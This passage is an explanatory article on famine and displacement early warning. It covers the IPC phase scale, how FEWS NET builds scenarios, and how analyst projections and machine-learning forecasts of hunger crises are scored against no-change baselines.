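# How Predictive Models Fail in Famine and Displacement Early Warning

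## What do early warning systems for hunger and displacement predict, and how?

Famine early warning means estimating, months ahead, where people will run short of food, so that governments and aid agencies can send help before people starve. Related forecasts cover armed conflict and forced displacement, where people flee their homes to another part of their country or across a border. By the end of 2022, about 250 million people faced acute food insecurity, according to the UN figures in Bertetti and colleagues' *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (2024).

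Aid agencies rely mainly on two sources for hunger forecasts. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is a US-funded service that the US Agency for International Development founded in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (the IPC) began as a scheme for Somalia in 2004 and is now a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional intergovernmental bodies. In both, analysts make the forecast by reading surveys, prices and rainfall data, debating what they mean and agreeing on a judgement. Researchers have also built statistical models, many using machine learning, that compute a forecast from data by a fixed procedure.

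### The IPC scale and the Famine thresholds

FEWS NET and the IPC describe hunger on the same five-phase scale, set out in the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021). The scale measures acute food insecurity, or food deprivation that threatens lives or livelihoods at a given time, whatever the cause.

| Phase | Condition of households | Acutely malnourished children under five | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
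|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meet food and other essential needs | under 5% | under 0.5 |
| 2 Stressed | Eat just enough, but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | under 0.5 |
| 3 Crisis | Have gaps in their food, or avoid them only by using up essential assets | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 |
| 4 Emergency | Have large gaps, or reduce them only by emergency measures and selling off assets | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 |
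| 5 Famine | Have an extreme lack of food after exhausting every way of coping | 30% or more | 2 or more |

The last two columns describe whole areas. Below Phase 5, analysts use them only as supporting evidence, because disease can also cause malnutrition and death where food is adequate. The line between Phases 2 and 3 matters a great deal in practice, because the IPC counts people in Phase 3 or worse as needing urgent action.

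Analysts assign an area the most severe phase for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. They add up the shares starting with the worst phase. In an example from the IPC manual, 20% of people are in Phase 1, 25% in Phase 2, 30% in Phase 3, 20% in Phase 4 and 5% in Phase 5. The share in Phase 5 is below the 20% threshold, but Phases 4 and 5 together make 25%, so the area is classified as Phase 4, even though three-quarters of its people are in less severe phases.

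This rule discards much information. If the share of an area's people in Phase 4 or worse rose from 21% to 35%, with few of them in Phase 5, the area would stay in Emergency, while a rise from 19% to 21% would move it from Crisis to Emergency. Scoring forecasts by area phase therefore tests whether they predict threshold crossings, some of which reflect large changes in people's lives and some very small ones.

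Phase 5, the top of the scale, is called Catastrophe for a household and Famine for an area. IPC (2024) sets three thresholds for Famine: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. In a district of 100,000 people, the last threshold means 20 deaths a day, not counting deaths from violence. Malnutrition and death lag behind hunger, so an area can contain thousands of starving households without meeting the thresholds for Famine.

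Analysts classify Famine "with solid evidence" when they have clear evidence that an area has reached all three thresholds. They classify it "with reasonable evidence" (formerly "Famine Likely") when they have clear evidence for two thresholds and good grounds for thinking that the area has reached the third. Both labels mean the same severity. The Famine Review Committee, a panel of four to six independent experts, must examine the case before either classification or a projection of Famine can be released. The review usually takes two to three weeks, according to FEWS NET's *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)*. A government or an international agency then makes any formal declaration. Between 2011 and October 2024, the IPC recorded four confirmed Famines (Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024), which gives forecasters very little to learn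 from.

### How FEWS NET builds a scenario

FEWS NET publishes a full outlook every February, June and October, with updates in the months between. Each outlook contains a current assessment and projections for the next eight months, split into two periods of about four months. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* divides the work into eight steps.

The analysts first choose the area and period to cover. The area is usually a livelihood zone, where households get their food and income in similar ways. They then describe the present situation and assign it a phase. Third, they write down assumptions, which all the later steps depend on. Each assumption is a judgement about the type, size and timing of a future event, and FEWS NET allows it to be based on current conditions, past experience, official projections, data or expert opinion. The analysts, who are mainly social scientists, draft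 the rainfall assumptions from seasonal forecasts and satellite images, and climate scientists review the drafts every month, according to Agrilinks' *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning*. To help predict the rains, the analysts may also look for what FEWS NET calls an analogue year, when the oceans and atmosphere were in a state similar to the present one.

In steps four and five, forecasters work out how the assumptions would affect poor households' income and food. In an example of the same reasoning from the IPC manual, poor households in one area normally grow enough maize to cover about 55% of their food for the year, and they get about 20% of their income from farm labour and from selling firewood and bush products. Forecasters expect weak rains from October to December, which would reduce both the households' own harvest and the paid work on other people's fields. There is no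 harvest between February and May, so the households would run down their stocks and then have to buy food with less money than usual.

The analysts use this to judge which phase households will be in (step six), then apply the 20% rule to the area (step seven). In the last step, they list events that could change the outcome, such as a failed rainy season or a surge in fighting.

The projected phase includes the effect of expected aid. If agencies have planned food assistance and will probably fund and deliver it, analysts count it among households' sources of food. An area mapped as Phase 3 may therefore include people who would be in Phase 4 without rations. FEWS NET also publishes maps with an exclamation mark on every area that would probably be at least one phase worse without aid, as FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* explains. The IPC likewise counts planned aid that agencies are likely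 to deliver, but not aid they have only just requested.

The analysis produces a single scenario, the most likely one. FEWS NET's *Scenario Development for Food Security Early Warning* (2018) presents this as a way to give decision-makers the estimates they need many months ahead, even though too many things affect food security for anyone to predict it definitively. But a single scenario doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. If the analysts thought Crisis had a 55% chance and Emergency 45%, the map would show Crisis.

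FEWS NET issues a "Risk of Famine" statement when Famine, the worst outcome, is not the most likely one but would probably result from a credible alternative scenario. *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (FEWS NET, 2021) defines a "credible" scenario as one with at least a "moderate" likelihood, the middle of five grades that run from very low to very high. It gives no numerical probability for any of the grades.

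### How the IPC reaches consensus

FEWS NET describes its work as "IPC-compatible". It uses the IPC's scale and key rules, but its analysts can publish without anyone else's agreement. In the IPC itself, a technical working group of officials, UN agencies and charities in each country must agree on the classification. The government hosts the group where feasible. The group follows a 12-step worksheet. The first two steps define the area and collect the evidence, the next four classify the present, five more project the future, and the last sets priorities for the response.

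Every piece of evidence gets a reliability score based on how sound the method was and how recent the data are. A well-run household survey from the current season, with at least 25 clusters (groups of households in the same place), counts as reliable. A smaller or older survey counts as somewhat reliable. An analysis needs only one fairly good measure of what households eat or how they cope, plus four other pieces of evidence. Local knowledge and notes from field trips generally do not count towards this minimum. The smallest survey that the IPC normally accepts has 90 households in five clusters. For a share of about 20%, the manual's formula gives a survey of this size a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points either way, at 90% confidence. A finding of 20% is compatible with anything from 11.5% to 28.5%, a range that extends well above and below the threshold that decides the phase.

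The indicators often disagree, so analysts have to interpret them. In Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, 44% of households had a "poor" food consumption score, which on its own would point to Phase 4 or worse. The working group noted that 13% of households scored "poor" even after the harvest in a normal year, and that the score probably overstated the problem because people there traditionally live on cereals and vegetables. Fewer than 10% of households had turned to emergency ways of coping, and the group classified the area as Phase 3.

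A different group might have decided differently. *Inside the black box*, a study of the consistency of IPC assessments, found that they often give the same indicators different weights in different places, and found some evidence that the weights change over time in the same place. The method is partly meant to allow for differences between places, since a low diet score is weaker evidence of hunger where the normal diet scores low. It is harder to justify changes over time in one place this way.

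The group can reach consensus without unanimity. An organisation that disagrees can record its minority view and, if the dispute concerns Phase 4, request an external review. The group makes projections in much the same way, and documents its assumptions about rain, prices, conflict and aid. By the end of the projected period, the evidence behind the current assessment may be up to 12 months old.

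These differences in method show up in the forecasts. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems in Somalia between 2017 and 2025. The systems agreed closely on current conditions, but FEWS NET projected Emergency and Famine much more often.

### What a statistical model does instead

A statistical model replaces the argument among analysts with a formula fitted to past data. The data form a table in which each row is one district in one month. The inputs, *x*, describe the district up to that month: rainfall compared with normal, the price of staple grain, the number of violent incidents nearby and, often, the current phase. The label, *y*, is the outcome to predict, for instance whether the district was in Phase 3 or worse six months later, a gap called the lead time.

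An algorithm then searches for a function *f* that brings *f(x)* as close as possible to *y* across all the rows, and the builder tests the function on later years that were not used to fit it. Given current inputs, the function returns a phase or a probability. If it returns a probability, someone must choose the cut-off above which it counts as an alarm. Lead times can exceed FEWS NET's eight months. Seyffer and colleagues cite a model by Busker and colleagues (2024) that predicts IPC phases up to 12 months ahead.

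Such models are often trained on classifications from FEWS NET or the IPC. A model trained this way predicts what analysts will conclude, which is close to predicting hunger but not the same, and it is also fitted to any inconsistencies in their past classifications.

The inputs can also mislead. Button (2026), in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, describes FEWS NET's attempt to track East African herds from satellite images. The satellites passed at noon, when the cattle were standing under trees for shade, so the images showed no cattle. Button also doubts that a model fitted to the herding economies and repeated droughts of the Horn of Africa would work in Latin America, where families may depend on coffee or mining. Button works for FEWS NET, which has an interest in concluding that its analysts are indispensable, but the difficulty is real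 for any fitted formula. An analyst can at least write down an assumption about an unprecedented war or export ban, though the assumption may be wrong.

In practice the two approaches overlap. FEWS NET's analysts draw on statistical models and satellite data, and its engineers use machine learning to clean and standardise data. It has also begun using large language models to extract causal links from thousands of its old reports.

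### Displacement, conflict and anticipatory action

Displacement and conflict models work the same way but predict different outcomes. Some displacement models predict how many people will have fled their homes in a country by the end of next year, or how many will arrive in a given district next month. Others predict whether the number will jump, because sudden increases leave agencies short of shelter and water. Conflict models commonly predict how many people will die in fighting in a country, or in a square on a map grid, during a coming month. Some give the probability that deaths will pass a set level. When a model predicts a count, evaluators usually measure how far it was from the actual figure. The simplest forecast to compare it with is that next month's figure will equal this month's.

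Agencies use such forecasts to plan budgets and position supplies, and some tie funding directly to them. In anticipatory action, they agree on the plan and the funding beforehand and release aid when a forecast or measurement crosses a preset threshold, called the trigger. According to Seyffer and colleagues, the UN's humanitarian office did this for Somalia in June 2020, when the combined effects of Covid-19, desert locusts and floods pushed projections of food insecurity past the threshold. An agency acts in vain if it releases aid and the predicted crisis does not follow, and anyone who designs a trigger has to decide how often that may happen.

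### How to score a forecast

That decision requires some measure of how good the forecast is. Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is a poor guide when crises are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 districts move to a worse phase over the next four months and the other 950 stay as they are. The no-change forecast predicts that every district will keep its present phase. An imaginary model raises an alarm for 80 districts, of which 30 get worse.

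| | No-change forecast | Model with 80 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations flagged | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 60% |
| Precision | undefined (no alarms) | 37.5% |

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that turn out right. The model correctly flagged 30 deteriorations and correctly forecast no deterioration in 900 districts, so its accuracy is 93%. The no-change forecast is more accurate, at 95%, but it misses every deterioration. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real deteriorations that the forecast flagged, here 30 of 50. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a deterioration, here 30 of 80.

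The odd result comes from the base rate, the frequency of the event in the data, which is 5% in this example. If no district improves, the accuracy of the no-change forecast is one minus the base rate, so it rises as deteriorations become rarer. An accuracy figure for any system, human or statistical, therefore means little unless it is compared with the no-change forecast's accuracy on the same districts. It also helps to count new crises separately from escalations of existing ones, since a system may predict one and miss the other.

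Precision also changes with the base rate. The imaginary model flags 60% of the districts that get worse and raises a false alarm in about 5% of those that do not (50 of 950). If these rates hold in a bad year when 200 districts deteriorate, the model flags 120 of them and raises about 42 false alarms. Its precision doubles to 74%, although it is no better at distinguishing districts that will deteriorate from those that will not. Lowering the cut-off for an alarm would raise sensitivity in either year, but usually reduce precision. The best balance depends on how harmful a missed crisis is compared with an unnecessary response, which no statistic can determine.

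Forecasts given as probabilities can also be tested for calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the districts given a 70% chance of deteriorating will do so. A forecaster who gave each of the 1,000 districts a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated if 50 of them deteriorated, but the forecasts wouldn't help an aid agency decide where to go. Still, calibration is the only one of these measures that tests whether a stated level of confidence is justified. Analysts' projections mostly can't be tested this way, because a single most likely phase comes without a probability and FEWS NET has not specified how often a scenario of "moderate" likelihood should come true.

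## How accurate have analysts' hunger projections been?

Researchers score a hunger projection by comparing the phase that analysts projected for an area with the current assessment published for it later. That assessment is a judgement and may be wrong, but no other record of outcomes covers so many places. At least five evaluations have scored FEWS NET this way, and one of them also covers the IPC. Most projections matched the later assessment. However, most areas stay in the same phase from one report to the next, so a forecaster can usually be right by predicting no change.

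### Accuracy against a no-change forecast

Bertetti and colleagues tested FEWS NET's projections against simple baselines, using its reports on 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 onwards. They divided each country into the areas where a district and a livelihood zone overlap, because FEWS NET's analysts work at that level. They compared each report's near-term projection with the current assessment in the next report, about four months later. The projected phase matched the assessed phase 78% of the time.

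The no-change forecast was right 76% of the time on the same areas (the paper prints "0.76%", evidently a typo). Taking the worse of the last two assessments was right 74% of the time, and repeating the assessment from the same season a year earlier was right 67% of the time. The analysts were more accurate than all three rules, but only slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast.

A skill score puts the margin in proportion. It is the share of the baseline's errors that a forecast eliminates:

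skill = (78 − 76) / (100 − 76) = 2/24 ≈ 8%

The analysts' projections were 78% accurate, compared with 76% for a forecast of no change. Their skill, meaning the share of the possible 24-point improvement they achieved, was therefore about 8%. Because both accuracy figures are rounded, the true skill could be from about 4% to 12%.

Analysts' work can be valuable even if their projections are little more accurate than a no-change forecast. That forecast already uses much of their knowledge, because it starts from their assessment of current conditions. Accuracy also gives correctly projecting a change no more weight than correctly projecting stability. If 24 of 100 areas change phase, analysts who are right about 75 of the 76 stable areas and 3 of the 24 changes score 78%. Analysts who are right about 62 of the stable areas and 16 of the changes get the same score. The first group would rarely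 give a useful warning, while the second would foresee two-thirds of the changes but wrongly project changes in 14 stable areas.

The scores for individual countries are hard to interpret for a similar reason. FEWS NET's accuracy was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. Bertetti and colleagues attribute Uganda's high score to its stability, since the country is food secure most of the time and a projection of Phase 1 is usually right. A no-change forecast would also score well in Uganda, but it would probably score badly in Somalia, where conditions change often. Analysts' projections may therefore add more information in Somalia than in Uganda despite their lower accuracy, but only a separate baseline for each country could confirm this.

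Accuracy was about 3% lower from 2020 onwards than in 2017–2019, even though more and better data had become available. The largest drop came in the summer of 2020, when analysts overestimated how much the pandemic would increase hunger.

### Why the scores differ between studies

*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) reports a higher accuracy of 84% across 25 African countries between 2009 and 2020. Backer and Billing divided the map into half-degree grid squares, about 55 km on a side at the equator, and scored each one. Bertetti and colleagues object that a large area with a single livelihood fills many squares and so counts many times. Backer and Billing also tested the mid-term projection, which looks further ahead and should be harder to get right, so their higher score probably reflects the grid or the earlier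 years rather than better forecasting.

The choice of method matters even more for individual countries. Krishnamurthy Reddiar (2020), in *Food Security Tipping Points*, a doctoral dissertation, evaluated FEWS NET's projections for six countries in the Greater Horn of Africa between 2011 and 2019. For three of them there are scores from both studies:

| Country | Bertetti and colleagues, from 2016 | Krishnamurthy Reddiar, 2011–2019 |
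|---|---|---|
| Somalia | 57% | 85% |
| South Sudan | 60% | 80% |
| Uganda | about 92% | 95% |

Krishnamurthy Reddiar's dissertation leaves out areas that were food secure throughout, which should have lowered the scores. But it also weights areas by population, adjusts the outcomes for the effect of aid, and divides Somalia into only 19 large livelihood zones. It isn't clear which of these three choices raised Somalia's score most. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for Somalia should say how it was calculated.

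Both studies found that projections are more accurate in Uganda than in Somalia or South Sudan. Within countries, Krishnamurthy Reddiar found an accuracy of 95% in cropping areas and about 80% in areas where people live wholly or partly by herding, which also tend to be more prone to hunger. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found a similar divide in Ethiopia from 2011 to 2017. Accuracy was high overall but lower in the food-insecure northeast than in the west.

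### How many crises did analysts foresee?

The no-change forecast misses every deterioration, so the share of deteriorations that analysts predict is a better test of how useful their warnings are. Krishnamurthy Reddiar counted 3,014 cases in the Horn in which an area worsened to Phase 3 or beyond, including those where an existing crisis deepened. FEWS NET had projected 1,949 of them, a sensitivity of 65%, and missed the other 1,065.

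This is much stronger evidence for the analysts than their two-point lead in accuracy. But they may have achieved some of this sensitivity by raising more false alarms. FEWS NET missed fewer than 20% of these deteriorations in the north of South Sudan, which had more of them than anywhere else in the region, but false alarms were also most prominent in South Sudan.

Across the region, analysts foresaw deteriorations better in places that had many of them (correlation 0.84). Parts of northern Somalia had only one, and FEWS NET missed it. Krishnamurthy Reddiar suggests that analysts learn what sets off a crisis in places where they see it happen repeatedly, while organisations become less vigilant elsewhere. Another possible reason, given the false alarms in South Sudan, is that analysts simply project crisis more often in places with a bad history. Both could be true, and in either case the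 warnings are weakest for areas that rarely have crises, where governments and aid agencies may also be least prepared. Choularton and Krishnamurthy likewise found that projections for Ethiopia had mixed accuracy when areas moved from food security into crisis.

### Severe phases and the direction of errors

Backer and Billing found that the accuracy of projections dropped sharply as the severity of hunger rose, and that the errors leaned towards projecting too much hunger. *Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024) cites their figure for Famine as 29%, and adds that it may be low because warnings of Famine prompted aid that prevented it. This explanation implies that 29% is a measure of precision, meaning that about seven in ten projections of Famine were not followed by Famine. The figure needs some care, because the paper also describes the 84% as the accuracy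 for Phase 3 or worse, whereas Backer and Billing give it as the overall accuracy. Famine is also so rare that any percentage for Phase 5 is based on few events.

Seyffer and colleagues provide more detail for Somalia from 2017 to 2025. They assigned each district the phase that covered most of its area and compared each system's projections with that system's later assessments.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
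|---|---|---|
| Projected phase was right | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projected phase was too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projected phase was too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Rounds of projections compared | 24 | 12 |

When either system projected Phase 3 or Phase 4 (Emergency), it was right less than half the time. A projection of Emergency was more often followed by a milder phase than by Emergency. These figures, too, are closer to precision than to sensitivity, because they measure how often a projected Emergency occurred, not how many Emergencies the systems failed to project.

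The small gap between 61.8% and 64.5% doesn't show that the IPC forecasts better. Most of the IPC's projections looked about two to five months ahead, which is easier than the roughly four to eight months FEWS NET's covered. But because of the publication schedules, Seyffer and colleagues had to use different rules to pair each system's projections with later assessments. They checked a FEWS NET projection for February to May against the assessment for February, and an IPC projection for the same months against the assessment for June, after the period had ended. An IPC projection could therefore be right about May and still count as wrong because conditions changed in June, while the last three months of the FEWS NET projection weren't checked at all. The IPC data also have a gap from June 2021 to July 2022, during a long drought. The comparison doesn't show whether either system did better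 than simply assuming no change, because it didn't include that baseline.

Krishnamurthy Reddiar found the opposite tendency, with underestimates making up 63% of errors across the Horn. Part of the disagreement is geographical. In that study, overestimates were common in Somalia and South Sudan, while underestimates were concentrated in Kenya and in northern, central and eastern Ethiopia. FEWS NET reports on 690 districts in Ethiopia and only 19 zones in Somalia, so Ethiopian errors probably account for a large share of the regional total.

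The adjustment for aid may explain some of the rest. Where FEWS NET judged that an area would have been one phase worse without aid, Krishnamurthy Reddiar counted the outcome as the worse phase. But FEWS NET's projections already allow for the aid that analysts expect. If analysts correctly projected that an area would be in Phase 3 with rations, the adjustment would change the outcome to Phase 4, and their projection would count as an underestimate unless it was adjusted too.

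### Rainfall, conflict and Somalia in late 2019

To find out why projections failed, Krishnamurthy Reddiar read all of FEWS NET's outlook reports for the region and linked the errors to events. Inaccurate drought projections accounted for 79% of errors, conflict for 13%, floods for 4%, food prices for 3% and pests for 1%. By this count, weather (drought and floods together) was about six times as important as conflict. The chapter is adapted from a journal article by Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, but *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (2020) describes uncertainty in weather forecasts as only twice as important as conflict.

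The second ratio may come from a different calculation. Hunger projections were better in seasons with better rainfall forecasts (a correlation of 0.49) and worse in areas with more conflict (−0.33). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation each factor accounts for, 0.24 and 0.11, a ratio of roughly two to one. Neither ratio deserves much weight, because one correlation compares seasons and the other compares places. Drought can also contribute to fighting and high prices, so it is artificial to assign each error a single cause. Rainfall is still clearly a major source of error. Choularton and Krishnamurthy also found a significant drop in accuracy in Ethiopia during the 2015–16 El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall across much of the world.

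Rainfall forecasts are part of the problem. The main seasonal forecast for the Horn gives probabilities for below-normal, near-normal and above-normal rain, each of which has occurred in a third of past years. According to Krishnamurthy Reddiar, the forecast probabilities range only from 33% to 45%. Even if they are perfectly calibrated, the outcome rated most likely will therefore fail to occur more often than not. FEWS NET's analysts still build their scenario on that outcome. Until 2009 they also published a worst-case scenario, and Krishnamurthy Reddiar suggests that they consider additional scenarios again when the rains are hard to predict.

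Somalia in 2019 is the best-known example of a failed rainfall assumption. The rains due in April came late, and in June FEWS NET's *Emergency (IPC Phase 4) expected in north-central areas* (2019) projected severe hunger among herders. The analysts assumed average rain for October to December, following a US government forecast. But they noted that this was uncertain because of El Niño and the Indian Ocean Dipole, a pattern of sea temperatures that can bring heavy rain to East Africa.

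One of the strongest Dipole events on record followed. By late October, parts of Somalia had received up to six times their normal rainfall, according to FEWS NET's *Flooding and slow recovery from drought drive Crisis (IPC Phase 3)* (2019). Floods displaced about 182,000 people, most of them in Beletweyne district, where water covered 85% of the main town. FEWS NET's accuracy in Somalia in the second half of 2019 was among the lowest Bertetti and colleagues recorded, and they blame the rainfall forecasts.

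This explanation looks incomplete when one compares the June projections with the October assessments:

| Livelihood zone | Projected in June for July–September | Projected in June for October onwards | Assessed in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Inland Pastoral | Emergency | Crisis | Stressed, but worse without aid |
| Guban Pastoral (northwest coast) | Emergency | Emergency | Crisis, but worse without aid |
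| Bay-Bakool Low Potential Agropastoral (south) | Crisis | Crisis | Emergency |

FEWS NET attributed the milder outcomes in the two northern zones to food aid. Aid reached about 1.04 million people a month from January to May, 47% fewer than in late 2018. After the UN and the Somali government expanded it, the number rose to 1.9 million a month from July to September. The exceptional rain fell mainly in the south, while rainfall was fairly normal in north-central Somalia and the rains were not yet established in the northeast. In Bay-Bakool, where outcomes were worse than projected, FEWS NET mainly blamed the failed earlier harvest, together with a lack of work and livestock.

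The timing doesn't fit well either. Under Bertetti and colleagues' pairing rule, the October assessment tests the June projection for June to September, a period that ended before most of the extreme rain fell. The rain may have mattered more for the next assessment, in early 2020, because FEWS NET expected it to lead eventually to above-average harvests and larger herds. The rainfall forecast failed badly, but by October unexpected aid had probably caused at least as many of the errors in the projected phases as the forecast had. The failed forecast could also cause errors in both directions, because the rain drove people from their homes but was expected to improve the food supply a few months later.

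### Is overestimation deliberate caution?

Seyffer and colleagues describe the overestimates in Somalia as consistent with a precautionary approach, because missing a crisis can lead to deaths, while a false alarm mainly wastes money. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*, a summary of the study for aid workers, makes the same argument but warns that overestimating could also trigger aid when needs are below the intended level. Krishnamurthy Reddiar suspects that analysts are extremely cautious in areas with frequent conflict. FEWS NET and the IPC gave Somalia almost identical average phases for current conditions, 2.26 and 2.28, but FEWS NET's projections averaged 2.43 and the IPC's 2.30. FEWS NET may be more cautious about the future, though differences in method and lead time could also explain the gap.

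Caution probably doesn't explain most of it. FEWS NET says that its projections show the most likely scenario, so analysts who deliberately chose a worse one would mislead readers about what the published phase means. Analysts can also warn of the worst outcome separately, through FEWS NET's "Risk of Famine" statement.

The errors are only partly consistent with deliberate caution. Caution should raise projections at every level, but when the two systems projected Phase 1 or 2 in Somalia, their errors were mostly underestimates. Any imperfect forecaster will make some errors of this kind. An area tends to receive a very severe projection partly because conditions are bad and partly because analysts have overrated the danger, so the outcome is often milder. The reverse happens with very mild projections. This effect can't explain all of the overestimation in Somalia, where FEWS NET overestimated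 more than twice as often as it underestimated, but it may explain much of the poor accuracy of Emergency projections.

The largest errors came towards the end of major droughts or after them. In one round in 2018, FEWS NET's projections were too severe in more than 30 districts. Seyffer and colleagues conclude that both systems tended to overestimate how long the effects of drought would last. A no-change forecast is also too severe when a crisis ends. These errors seem more like a failure to foresee recovery than deliberate caution.

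Probabilities would help separate caution from error. If analysts gave Emergency a 40% chance, an aid agency could decide for itself whether that was enough to act on, and researchers could test the forecasts for calibration. *CERES* (2026), which presents an automated forecasting system, notes that neither FEWS NET nor the IPC publishes probabilities or keeps a running public check of its forecasts against outcomes. Its developers have an interest in pointing out what established systems lack, but they are right that forecasting a single phase hides how cautious the analysts were.

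Most errors are small, but this second defence of the projections is weak. Bertetti and colleagues found that 98.7% of errors were of only one phase. In Somalia, the share was 93.3% for FEWS NET and 96.9% for the IPC. Errors this small are easy to achieve on a five-phase scale, since someone who projected Phase 2 for every area would be at most one phase out wherever the outcome was Phase 1, 2 or 3. Seyffer and colleagues also found that overestimates at the severe end, where projections matter most, often exceeded one phase.

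An error of one phase can affect whether aid is released. The Red Cross's drought plan for Zimbabwe, for instance, releases some of its aid only when FEWS NET projects Phase 4. But because of the 20% rule, some one-phase errors reflect only a tiny difference in the number of hungry people. Bertetti and colleagues suggest scoring the share of households that analysts classify correctly instead of the share of areas. Those errors would then count as small, while overlooking half of a district's hungry people would count as a large error.

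## Does machine learning predict hunger crises better?

Statistical models can forecast fairly well which districts will be in crisis a few months from now, but only modestly better than a forecast that assumes no change. In the largest test so far, published in 2026, models could not satisfactorily predict which districts would get worse. Few studies have compared models with analysts on equal terms, so the evidence that models forecast better than analysts is weak. However, models are faster and cheaper, and can cover places that analysts have not assessed.

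### The early claims

The first studies reported large gains, but mostly over weak methods. *A data-driven approach improves food insecurity crisis prediction* (Lentz, Michelson and colleagues, 2019) fitted a model to Malawian data from 2010–11, including food prices, rainfall and demographics, to forecast hunger in 2013. The model correctly identified 83–99% of the most food-insecure village clusters, depending on the measure of hunger, while the prevailing approach identified 0–10%.

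Part of this gap probably comes from scale. Analysts give a whole area one phase, so their map can't show a hungry village in a mostly food-secure area. The 83–99% figure is also a sensitivity, which a model can raise by flagging more villages. Across all villages, the best forecasts by Lentz and colleagues were right 65–88% of the time.

*Predicting Food Crises* (Andree, Chamorro Elizondo and colleagues, 2020), a World Bank paper, used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random part of the data. The model covers 1,162 districts in 21 countries and can estimate each one's probability of being in crisis 12 months later (World Bank, *Modeling food crises*). It doesn't use past phases, so it can run where no recent assessment exists. A standard model would nearly always predict "no crisis", the most common outcome. To avoid this,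 the user chooses how heavily to weight a missed crisis relative to a false alarm, and the model minimises the weighted total of both errors. It clearly beat linear models, while more complex deep learning brought no further improvement. The random forest's forecasts compared favourably with experts' outlooks, particularly at long lead times, where analysts have least to offer because FEWS NET's projections stop at eight months.

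Westerveld, van den Homberg and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting transitions in the state of food security with machine learning*, took on the harder task of predicting changes of phase, in Ethiopia. They scored the model by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1 and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

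For deteriorations, the model's F1 was at least twice that of the best baseline, but that baseline was a dummy classifier, which ignores the inputs. The model's average F1 across the types of transition was 0.51 at three months and, surprisingly, 0.61 at seven, possibly because more areas change phase over the longer period and F1 tends to rise with the base rate. *Forecasting changes in the state of food security with machine learning* (Houston, 2021) reports that the Netherlands Red Cross, whose data team helped to build the model, saw it as a candidate for anticipatory action.

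A later model for the Horn of Africa (Busker and colleagues, 2024) explained more than 60% of the variation in phases up to three months ahead. At that lead time, however, it predicted only 20% of the 96 crisis onsets in herding areas, and 20–50% of the 22 onsets in areas that combine herding and farming. Analysts may be no better at predicting onsets, since the model's eight-month forecasts for the mixed areas performed about as well as FEWS NET's between 2019 and 2022.

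### Forecasting from the news

The most striking early result came from newspaper text. Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023), in *Predicting food crises using news streams*, searched 11.2 million English-language articles for phrases that writers link to hunger, such as "failed rains" or "locusts". They kept 167 phrases that helped predict FEWS NET's phases in an early part of the data. For each district and month, they calculated the share of local articles that mentioned each phrase, and used these shares and past phases as inputs to a random forest.

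A district counted as having an outbreak when it rose from Phase 2 or below to Phase 3 or worse and stayed there for at least two periods. The test data contained 1,852 outbreaks.

| Forecast | Outbreaks predicted (sensitivity) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET's experts | 51% | 71% |
| Model with conflict, price and weather data | 62% | 80% |
| Model with news | 77% | 80% |
| Model with both | 91% | 80% |

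The comparison with the experts favors the models in two ways. First, Balashankar and colleagues found the cut-offs that gave the models 80% precision by trying many values on the test data, an advantage the experts didn't have. Second, flagging an outbreak in July–September requires the model's forecast for October–December, and the inputs to that forecast include the phase that analysts assigned for July–September. The 91% is therefore not the sensitivity of a warning issued before the outbreak. All three models share these advantages, so the gain from adding news is more credible than the gain over the experts.

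Balashankar and colleagues also compared the size of errors in predicting the phase itself. The root mean square error was 0.19 for the experts, 0.15 for the model without news and 0.08 for the combined model. If these errors are in phases and every miss was by one phase, the experts were right about 96% of the time, far above the 78–84% that other evaluations of FEWS NET found. The figures may be on another scale, so they can only be used to rank the forecasts. The main comparisons also leave out the no-change forecast.

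News may still contain information that other data lack. In Yambio, South Sudan, articles about pests peaked in September 2016 as the fall armyworm spread, five months before the district moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3. The satellite vegetation index peaked only one month before the move. But this case was chosen in hindsight, and the forecasts were less accurate where newspapers reported less.

Some of the caveats disappeared when the result reached a wider audience. *Reading between the lines*, an article for policymakers by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, claims "46% higher accuracy compared to existing systems". In the original study, adding news to the researchers' own model increased the number of outbreaks it predicted by 46%, from 1,145 to 1,677. The figure is a gain in sensitivity over the same model without news, not over any existing warning system.

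### A simple rule in Malawi

In *Assessing the utility of machine learning for predicting food sufficiency*, Tomes, Gholami and colleagues (2025) used the Malawi surveys that Lentz and colleagues had used, along with two later ones. They tried to predict the months in which many households in a community would run out of food. They compared their models with simply assuming that each community would be in the same condition as its nearest neighbour had been in the previous survey, usually two or three years earlier.

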